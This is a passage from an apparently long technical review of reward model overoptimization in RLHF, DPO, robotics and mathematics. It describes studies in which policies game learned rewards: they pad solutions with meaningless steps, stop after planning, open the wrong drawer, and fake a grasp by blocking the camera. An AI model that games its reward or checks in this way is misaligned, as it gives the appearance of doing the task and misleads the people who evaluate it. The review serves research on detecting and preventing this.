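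In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts written to provoke harmful replies, and an AI judge supplied the gold reward. With the weaker of two reward models, quality fell at large $n$, and soft selection reduced the decline. The weaker reward model had 7 billion parameters and the stronger one 8 billion, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, which gives no weight to outputs below a threshold score and a weight that rises linearly with the score above it. With the right setting, its worst-case shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and does not grow with $n$. But that setting depends on the proxy's error, which a developer does not know without gold labels.

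Khalaf and colleagues tested another variant, which draws a random number of samples (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and keeps the best. If the reward is the proxy percentile, the resulting policy is within 0.007 nats of the ideal outcome of RL with a KL penalty. Gold reward under this method also rose and then fell in their experiments, which suggests that the decline is not specific to best-of-n.

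### Measured declines at large n

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of this decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a verifier with 6 billion parameters to predict whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct, then used it to pick the best of many solutions. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Accuracy was measured against known answers rather than by a gold model, so scoring errors by such a model cannot explain the fall.

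Huang and colleagues tested larger pools on the same kind of problem (the GSM8K dataset), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. With the smallest of four reward models, accuracy on GSM8K rose with $n$ and then declined. The table gives the change in accuracy from the initial policy, Phi-3-Mini, at 8,192 samples per problem.

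| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the three larger reward models, choosing from 8,192 samples still beat taking a single sample on every task, though accuracy could have peaked at a smaller number of samples and then fallen. On GSM8K, the threshold rule helped most with the smallest reward model, where it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the two largest, it did no better than ordinary best-of-n. The other tasks did not follow this pattern. On MATH, the rule made almost no difference with the smallest reward model but raised the gain with the largest from 21.7% to 26.7%.

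The safe number of samples varied widely across these results. With one verifier, accuracy began to fall after 400 samples, while some later reward models still gave a large net gain at 8,192. The best number also varies between prompts. A policy needs seven samples for a 99% chance of at least one right answer to a problem it solves in half of its attempts, but 459 for a problem it solves in 1% of them. A developer who sets the same $n$ for both problems will draw too many samples for the easy one or too few for the hard one.

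## Overoptimization without a reward model: direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Although the policy has no fixed proxy to exploit, true quality can still rise and then fall during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It became popular because training on a fixed dataset, without generating any outputs, is simpler than RL and takes less compute. DPO and its variants with other loss functions are known as direct alignment algorithms.

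### How the policy becomes its own reward model

DPO starts from the KL-penalized objective of RLHF, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (not the coefficient in the fitted curves) and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the initial policy. For any reward $r$, define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective shows that a policy $\pi$ achieves

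$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

on prompt $x$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remaining log-ratio into the ordinary reward model loss gives the DPO loss,

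$$L=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward. Training fits it to the preference pairs exactly as one would fit a reward model, but the trained network is the policy.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to express a preference. A one-point lead in reward, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, requires $z=1$. To reach this, the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one must rise by a factor of 7.4 with $\beta=0.5$, about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$, and about $10^{43}$ with $\beta=0.01$. A small $\beta$ therefore permits a large KL divergence.

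However, it does not fix the divergence. Most pairs appear in the data once, with a single label, and the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as $z$ grows. Two other algorithms, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), use losses that stop falling once the margin is large enough.

| Algorithm | Loss on one pair | Margin at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
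| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | None; it always falls as z grows |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | z = 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Any z of 1 or more |

In direct preference optimization, the implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, so researchers define overoptimization slightly differently, as a fall in gold reward while the KL divergence keeps growing.

### The rise and fall in win rate

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) noticed that a dialogue model's quality dropped slightly late in training and asked whether this was overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs from the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues. They ran DPO, IPO and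 SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ at each size, for one pass over the data. The gold reward was the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three algorithms, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint usually did best after only 25% of the data, then got worse while their divergence kept growing. The team saw similar declines with DPO and SLiC when it trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on dialogue data.

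Individual points on these curves are uncertain. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the team did not repeat runs with different random seeds. The evidence that the decline is real is that it appears across many settings.

The RL formula of Gao and colleagues, with win rate in place of gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the square root of the divergence, fit about as well as the RL formula. The data therefore support using $d$ as the variable, but they don't show whether quality falls gradually, as with RL, or more steeply, as with best-of-n. The fitted coefficients also aren't comparable with the original ones, since a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

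The smallest policy overoptimized almost at once and moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones at the same $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another, although Lambert suggests that direct alignment makes the trade-off easier to manage because developers can work with fixed KL distances. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

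Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected where gold reward peaked. The DPO results may differ because a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models withstand more optimization.

Two later studies also found the decline, but with the peak at different points in training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same summarization task with three random seeds. A learned reward model provided the gold reward and also labelled the training pairs. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data.

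Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on general instructions. Their DPO win rates rose for the first few passes over the data, then dropped significantly. They updated only small added modules, roughly 1% of the parameters, which may have made the policy change more slowly. The different tasks and settings could also explain why the decline came later, so a peak at 25% of the data is not a general rule.

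The training loss is a poor guide to the peak. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not have the best win rate. In the 2024 experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to win rate among policies of the same size. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: a change in the policy can lower the DPO loss without raising the win rate, even when the training pairs come from the current policy.

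### How much length explains

Labellers often prefer longer answers, and a policy can learn this more easily than it can learn what makes an answer good. Rafailov and colleagues had each policy write summaries for new posts and tested how well summary length alone predicted the implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in that reward for smaller policies, and more at every size when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data.

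Length is unlikely to be the whole cause of the decline. Its share of the implicit reward was largest in the runs with small KL budgets, while quality fell mainly in those with large ones. (Length could still have a bigger absolute effect in the latter, where the implicit rewards themselves may vary more.)

When the team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a correction for length, win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. At small KL budgets, the corrected policy also had a lower uncorrected win rate than the ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that a length correction did not prevent the decline at $\beta=0.01$.

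### Why the loss permits a decline

According to the 2024 study, this happens because preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so making both outputs in a pair ten times less probable does not change the loss. That probability must move to other outputs, and the loss does not restrict which ones.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose one labeller prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. If the reference policy gives the first two answers equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal minimizes the DPO loss. Probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% give the same loss as 1%, 1% and 98%, even if the third answer is terrible. With RLHF, the policy would generate the third answer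 during training, and the reward model would score it, correctly or not.

They also trained a small network to choose sequences of actions, using three demonstrations and a single preference pair. All three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, although the amounts varied a lot between repeated DPO runs. This shows that such a shift can occur, but a dataset of one pair exaggerates it.

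The evidence from the language models only partly fits the explanation. As it predicts, the preferred summaries in the data became less probable during training. But win rate improved during the first part of that fall and declined only later, so moving probability away from the data isn't harmful in itself. The explanation also doesn't predict where win rate peaks. And it applies equally to IPO, whose loss uses the same difference of log-ratios, yet IPO overoptimized less. Both the freedom that the loss leaves and the growth of the margin therefore seem to matter.

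Nguyen and colleagues focus on the KL penalty built into the loss. Let $\rho=z/\beta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios. For small $\rho$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term favours the chosen output, and the squared term limits how far the policy moves. If the pairs came from the current policy, the squared term would push the policy in a direction that reduces KL divergence. Offline pairs come from an earlier policy, so the squared term becomes a worse substitute for a KL penalty as training proceeds. In a four-action example with a small $\beta$, it could push the policy partly in the wrong direction.

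Their remedy, importance sampling, gives more weight, up to a cap, to pairs whose outputs the current policy is likely to produce. At $\beta=0.01$, this removed the decline, and the policy settled at about $d=5.5$, or 30 nats. The result is consistent with their account but does not prove it, because the weights shrank during training, which reduced the updates and acted much like early stopping, as the team acknowledges.

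Statistical theory also describes the problem in terms of how well the data cover a policy's outputs. Barla and colleagues use the coverage coefficient $C$ from the analysis of best-of-n, but compare the policy with the distribution that produced the training outputs instead of the initial policy. In one of their examples, the best of three answers makes up 93% of the data and the rarest 3%. A policy that always gives the best answer has $C=1.1$, and one that always gives the rarest has $C=33$. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest $C$ of any policy, because training may lead to a rare answer that looks good only because of a few lucky labels.

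Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours outputs that all of them give reasonable probability. This resembles the cautious combination of reward models that Coste and colleagues tested. With two or three policies, win rates rose and then levelled off. However, the proof that only the target policy's coverage matters applies to a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and answers.

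The same comparison included χPO, a DPO variant with a stronger penalty on large departures from the reference policy. χPO had avoided the decline in the summarization experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. On instruction data written by other models, its best win rate was 70.7% for Llama and 82.8% for Mistral, compared with 76.1% and 87.2% for PEPO. χPO's guarantee assumes that the training outputs came from the reference policy, which is often false for public datasets.

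### An AI judge as the gold reward

GPT-4 has biases, so a falling win rate may not mean that people would like the summaries less. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters. People preferred DPO's summaries to those of a PPO policy 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

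GPT-4 agreed with individual raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another, which supports its use for comparing policies. But the raters did not judge outputs from successive stages of training as a policy's quality declined, so the study doesn't show whether the agreement holds for overoptimized text. If summaries grow longer during training and GPT-4 favours longer ones, it will overrate the later summaries, and the measured peak in quality will come after the true one.

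The choice of judge can reverse a result. When Nguyen and colleagues trained policies on dialogue data, a learned reward model gave length-corrected DPO a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at 83.9% against 81.8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, length-corrected DPO had a much lower win rate than ordinary DPO, at 58.0% against 71.1%. Without human ratings, we can't tell which judge was closer to the truth. The rise and fall in summary quality is better supported than such comparisons between methods, because it appeared both with GPT-4 and with a learned reward model as the gold standard.

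### Fresh outputs and repeated rounds

If the trouble comes from training on outputs the policy no longer produces, training on fresh outputs should help. Online DPO generates new pairs from the current policy during training, and a reward model or AI judge usually labels them, which brings back an explicit proxy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues found that online and offline methods both overoptimize, but online methods lose less quality and perform better at a given KL divergence. Differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the gap.

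Iterative DPO works in rounds, and each round's final policy usually becomes the reference for the next. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that updating both the reference and the data makes good outputs easier to reach. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy labels have distorted one round's policy, using it as the next reference carries the error forward and may amplify it. Each new reference also resets the measured divergence to zero, so a policy can stay close to its reference in every round and still end up far from the initial policy.

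*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) shows both effects on a narrow task. It uses up to six rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous one, to train a model that describes another language model's internal activations in words. Over the rounds, the descriptions recovered more of the original content but also became more repetitive, so the team chose a checkpoint by validation performance instead of keeping the last one.

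## Games, robots and mathematics, where the true score is known

Most of the experiments described so far used a model to judge quality, so scoring errors could explain some of the measured decline. In video games, simulated robotics and problems with known answers, a program can compute the true score instead.

### Learned rewards before large language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a policy playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The reward model learned from people's choices in the usual way, except that people kept comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour throughout training. The policy never received the true reward, which the team used only to measure the results.

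Policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary RL on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. Atari was harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons, the policy for Q*bert never got past the first level.

Results were poor when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The comparisons came from the true reward, so labelling mistakes cannot explain the failure. The team attributes the failure to changes in the policy's behaviour as it learns, which mean that a reward model trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward.

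OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball because it had moved between the ball and the camera. Evaluators mistakenly approved this behaviour. More comparisons would not have helped, because the evaluators would have kept making the same mistake. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

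In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the approach on nine games and started each policy from recordings of a skilled player. Most of their runs used a simulated annotator whose preferences followed the game score, with up to 6,800 comparisons per run. The table compares the final scores with those of the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

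| Game | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, because the annotator judged less than 1% of the policy's experience. Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, which record which clip was better but not by how much. In Seaquest, the reward model failed to learn how much more valuable it is to bring rescued divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

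The team also produced overoptimization, which is distinct from these shortfalls. They froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score fell sharply.

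Each frozen reward model had already trained one successful policy, so it was accurate on the situations that policy had met, but the new policy presumably reached others. Ibarz and colleagues also point to timing errors. Their reward models matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and a policy can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. When the reward model kept learning, the annotator could penalize an exploit as soon as it became common. The score still dropped at times while predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but in their experiments exploitation persisted only with frozen reward models.

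Replacing the simulated annotator with people made the learned reward diverge from the game score in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball sometimes increased the learned reward because it led to an easy hit on the restart. People also mislabelled 5–10% of the comparisons, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. Although the game score is exact, in these cases it partly reflects how far the annotator's goal differed from the game designer's.

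By 2018, researchers had seen true reward fall while a learned reward rose, and had found that fresh labels largely prevented this. They had also used a simulated annotator with a known reward, a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton later adapted to language models. These early studies plotted reward against training steps and did not measure KL divergence, so their results cannot be used to test the later formulas for the peak in true reward. Pan and colleagues showed similar declines with hand-written rewards.

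### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Reward models for robots now often judge a task from camera images and a written instruction. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against such a model. Their simulator recorded the position of every object, which the reward model could not access, and used it to classify each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or any other failure. On the main task, a success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, and a wrong-object failure meant opening the upper drawer instead.

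The policy had 252 million parameters and trained with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. As a control, the team repeated the training with the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Training reward | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
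|---|---|---|
| Robometer (learned) | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B (learned) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion (exact) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training against either learned reward made the robot open the wrong drawer far more often. A developer who tracked only the success rate would miss this, because that rate improved steadily with all three rewards. Gold reward did not fall, so this is not overoptimization by the usual definition.

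Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem in advance either. It scored a random success from the initial policy above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because the other failures were much more common and easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the same one from which DPO starts. That policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$. When the penalty $\beta$ is large, the share of an outcome $c$ changes by a factor of about

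$$1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average proxy reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both successes and wrong-object failures grew at the expense of the low-scoring other failures.

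This is the first of two regimes the team describes. In the second, optimization is strong enough that the outcome depends on which attempts score highest. If those are wrong-object failures, they replace successes as well as other failures, and the success rate falls. A made-up example shows how one reward model can produce both regimes. Suppose every wrong-object failure scores 0.7, every success 0.6 and every other failure 0.2.

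| Strength of optimization, 1/β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 28% | 49% |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 26% | 71% | 2% |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

The success rate peaks when $1/\beta$ is about 6. At that point the policy's average score reaches 0.6, so a success no longer scores above average. The scores alone are enough to produce the rise and fall of gold reward.

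Direct evidence for the second regime is limited and comes from a simpler set-up, in which the policy stayed frozen and a small network steered it by choosing among 24 fixed sequences of random noise. In two drawer runs with this set-up, wrong-object failures came to dominate and successes fell. Across 26 such settings, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes.

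The team tested the formula more strictly on a second task by making its predictions before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it mostly stacked the decoy in place of the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. The team predicted that training would amplify wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

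The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, in 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained in simulation against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on task completion. The size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues recommend comparing these average scores before any training. The comparison correctly predicted the direction of the result in all nine of their main studies, seven of them in advance, and needed at most 512 attempts by the initial policy. But it only covers failures that someone has thought to define. For training in simulation, they also propose that after each attempt the simulator return every object the instruction does not name to its original place, and that Robometer score new images of the scene. With this change, successes on the drawer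 task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9.

### From step scores to a single reward

A process reward model scores each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Developers hope that this will teach a policy more than a single check of the final answer. To train on the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, they have to combine them, and there are three obvious ways:

$$\sum_{k=1}^n r_k,\qquad \min_k r_k,\qquad \prod_{k=1}^n r_k.$$

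Summing the rewards from each step is standard in RL. Taking the minimum scores a solution by its worst step. If each step's score is an independent probability that the step is correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct.

The choice determines whether padding pays. Take a solution with five useful steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
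|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful steps | 4.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| With 10 trivial steps added, each scoring 0.98 | 14.58 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| With 100 meaningless steps added, each scoring 0.13 | 17.78 | 0.13 | almost 0 |

When step scores are summed, any step with a positive score adds reward, even one that the reward model rates as almost certainly wrong. A correct final answer adds only a fixed amount, so enough extra steps will always outweigh it. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum score or, if scores are between 0 and 1, the product. However, the minimum and the product have the opposite weakness of favoring short solutions, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score.

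### What policies learn from step rewards

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO on the MATH dataset, adding the sum of the step scores to a reward for the correct answer. The policy padded its solutions with extra steps, and its accuracy ended up below that of a policy trained on the correct-answer reward alone. In one example, the policy wrote five terse steps such as "Understand pattern", then steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The meaningless steps shown scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole solution earned a return of 146.42.

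Gao, Xu and colleagues checked that the reward was at fault by inserting nonsense or repeated steps into correct solutions. The padded versions earned far more reward than the originals, even with a penalty for length. A reward model that scored only the finished solution caused no padding, but it did no better than checking the answer.

Their two remedies limit the total reward. The first subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scored 0.13 gets −0.77, so padding can never add reward. The second uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total does not grow with the number of steps. The team reports that both remedies stabilized training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

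*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that summing step scores can also teach a policy to stop too early. The team trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The reward model did well on a standard test, in which it chose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem. Its choices were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy on the sum of these scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the 39.5% it scored before this training.

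The policy had learned to plan a solution without carrying it out. In RL, each step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.5 each, then a correct calculation that scores 0.2 and a wrong one that scores −1. The first planning step gets credit of $1.5+0.2-1=0.7$, so training makes it more likely even though the solution fails. The wrong calculation gets −1 and becomes less likely. A policy can therefore earn more by planning without calculating. This reward model gave wrong steps negative scores, so attempting a solution was risky. This is probably why the policy stopped after planning, whereas the one trained by Gao, Xu and colleagues kept adding steps.

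Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with an approximation to the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In the example, all five steps get −1. Training then stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a policy trained only on correct answers. The new method also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps.

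The minimum delayed the decline but did not prevent it. At step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. The policy had started to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model of this type scores each step from the text so far, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if nothing follows. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed in this way. DeepSeek had already listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The 49.3% is therefore the score at the peak, before the decline, and a developer would need correct answers to know when to stop training.

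Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%, and training remained stable. Summed over the five benchmarks, this policy beat the one trained only on correct answers by 25 points, but 22.5 of those points came from a single benchmark. The mixture also did best on two other base models, leading the next-best method by 2.0 and 2.7 points on average. Training with the sum still collapsed at step 25, even with the mixture. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards on a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions, some of which the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps.

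### An exact check on the reasons

Checking a mathematical answer does not show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can score the reasons exactly. The policy has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so the program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision.

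The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a minimal set of features that the explanation covers. If three features determine the decision and an explanation cites them and five others, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.55.

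The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against this exact verifier, and then against seven kinds of flawed verifier while the exact one scored every output. True reward started at 0.731 on access rules the policy had not trained on. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier used for training | Its flaw | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
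| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores superfluous features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads features at random | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads features at random | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
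| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | Relies on a language model's reading | 0.865 |

Only the policies trained against the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers padded their explanations, citing more and more features, up to an average of 8.6 in one run. Against the sufficiency verifier, proxy reward reached 0.940 on the test requests while true reward fell to 0.667. The outdated verifier often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and training against it did no detectable harm.

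The outcome-only verifier failed for another reason. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so its outputs usually earned the same reward. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between outputs, and in 137 of 150 steps there were none, so the policy's true reward changed little.

Random noise did more damage than the earlier evidence on random errors would suggest, but the noise here was heavy. When each of ten features is misread 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations have at least one feature misread. The noisy verifiers also scored the policy too low, so they would not have given a developer a false impression of progress.

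After these runs, the team measured each verifier's selection error $s$, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, on the kind of access rules used in training. They then fitted the damage, meaning the shortfall from the policy trained on the exact reward, with

$$\text{damage}\approx b\,s\,u,$$

where $u$ is the share of training steps that provided any signal. The coefficient $b$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. Overrating therefore did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. A plausible reason is that a verifier that overrates some easy behaviour gives the policy something to aim for, whereas one that underrates good behaviour mostly wastes training.

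Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software, a second model family and several other changes. The padding recurred in all ten runs with the sufficiency verifier, and the damage was positive in all ten and statistically clear in seven. The recall-only verifier again did harm, and overrating again did more damage than underrating. The size of the damage did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the team tested several explanations without finding the cause. The coefficients in the formula were also about a third as large or smaller, so it cannot predict how much damage a given flaw will do.

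In one comparison, a version of Phi-3.5-mini that started out weaker lost almost none of its true score, while a version with more preliminary training lost 0.087 under the same conditions. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, but the comparison consists of a single pair of runs.

The team finally tested the policies on five real access policies from public sources. The policy trained against the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision. It nevertheless had the highest combined score, 0.779, because its near-perfect recall on these access policies outweighed the superfluous features. The combined score had revealed this padding in training but did not reveal it here, even though the score was exact.

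## Language models and rubrics as reward models

For tasks that have no exact score, such as answering medical questions or writing stories, developers increasingly take the reward from a language model that states its judgment in words. These judges can be more accurate than ordinary reward models, and people can often read their reasons, but policies still learn to exploit them.

### Three kinds of written judgment

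An ordinary reward model is called scalar because it returns a single number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output and states its preference in words. It reads a prompt $x$ and two outputs, $y_A$ and $y_B$, and writes which one is better, with or without a critique. If the label for the pair is $l$ (A or B), training minimizes

$$L=-\log P(l\mid x,y_A,y_B),$$

so the model learns to predict the label as it would predict any other word. Most RL algorithms need a number for each output. Developers often get one by having the model compare the output with a reference answer and taking the probability of a verdict in the output's favour.

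A reasoning reward model analyses the outputs at length before it gives a verdict. Preference data rarely include analyses to imitate, so developers can train the reward model with RL too. The model writes several analyses of each pair and receives a reward for each one whose verdict matches the label. This trains it to match the labels on the training pairs, but the reward doesn't depend on whether its reasons are sound.

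A rubric verifier checks one output against a list of criteria written for that prompt. For each criterion $k$, it returns $g_k=1$ if it finds the criterion met and $g_k=0$ if not. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues use the reward

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which is the weighted share of criteria that the output satisfies, counting an avoided fault as a success.

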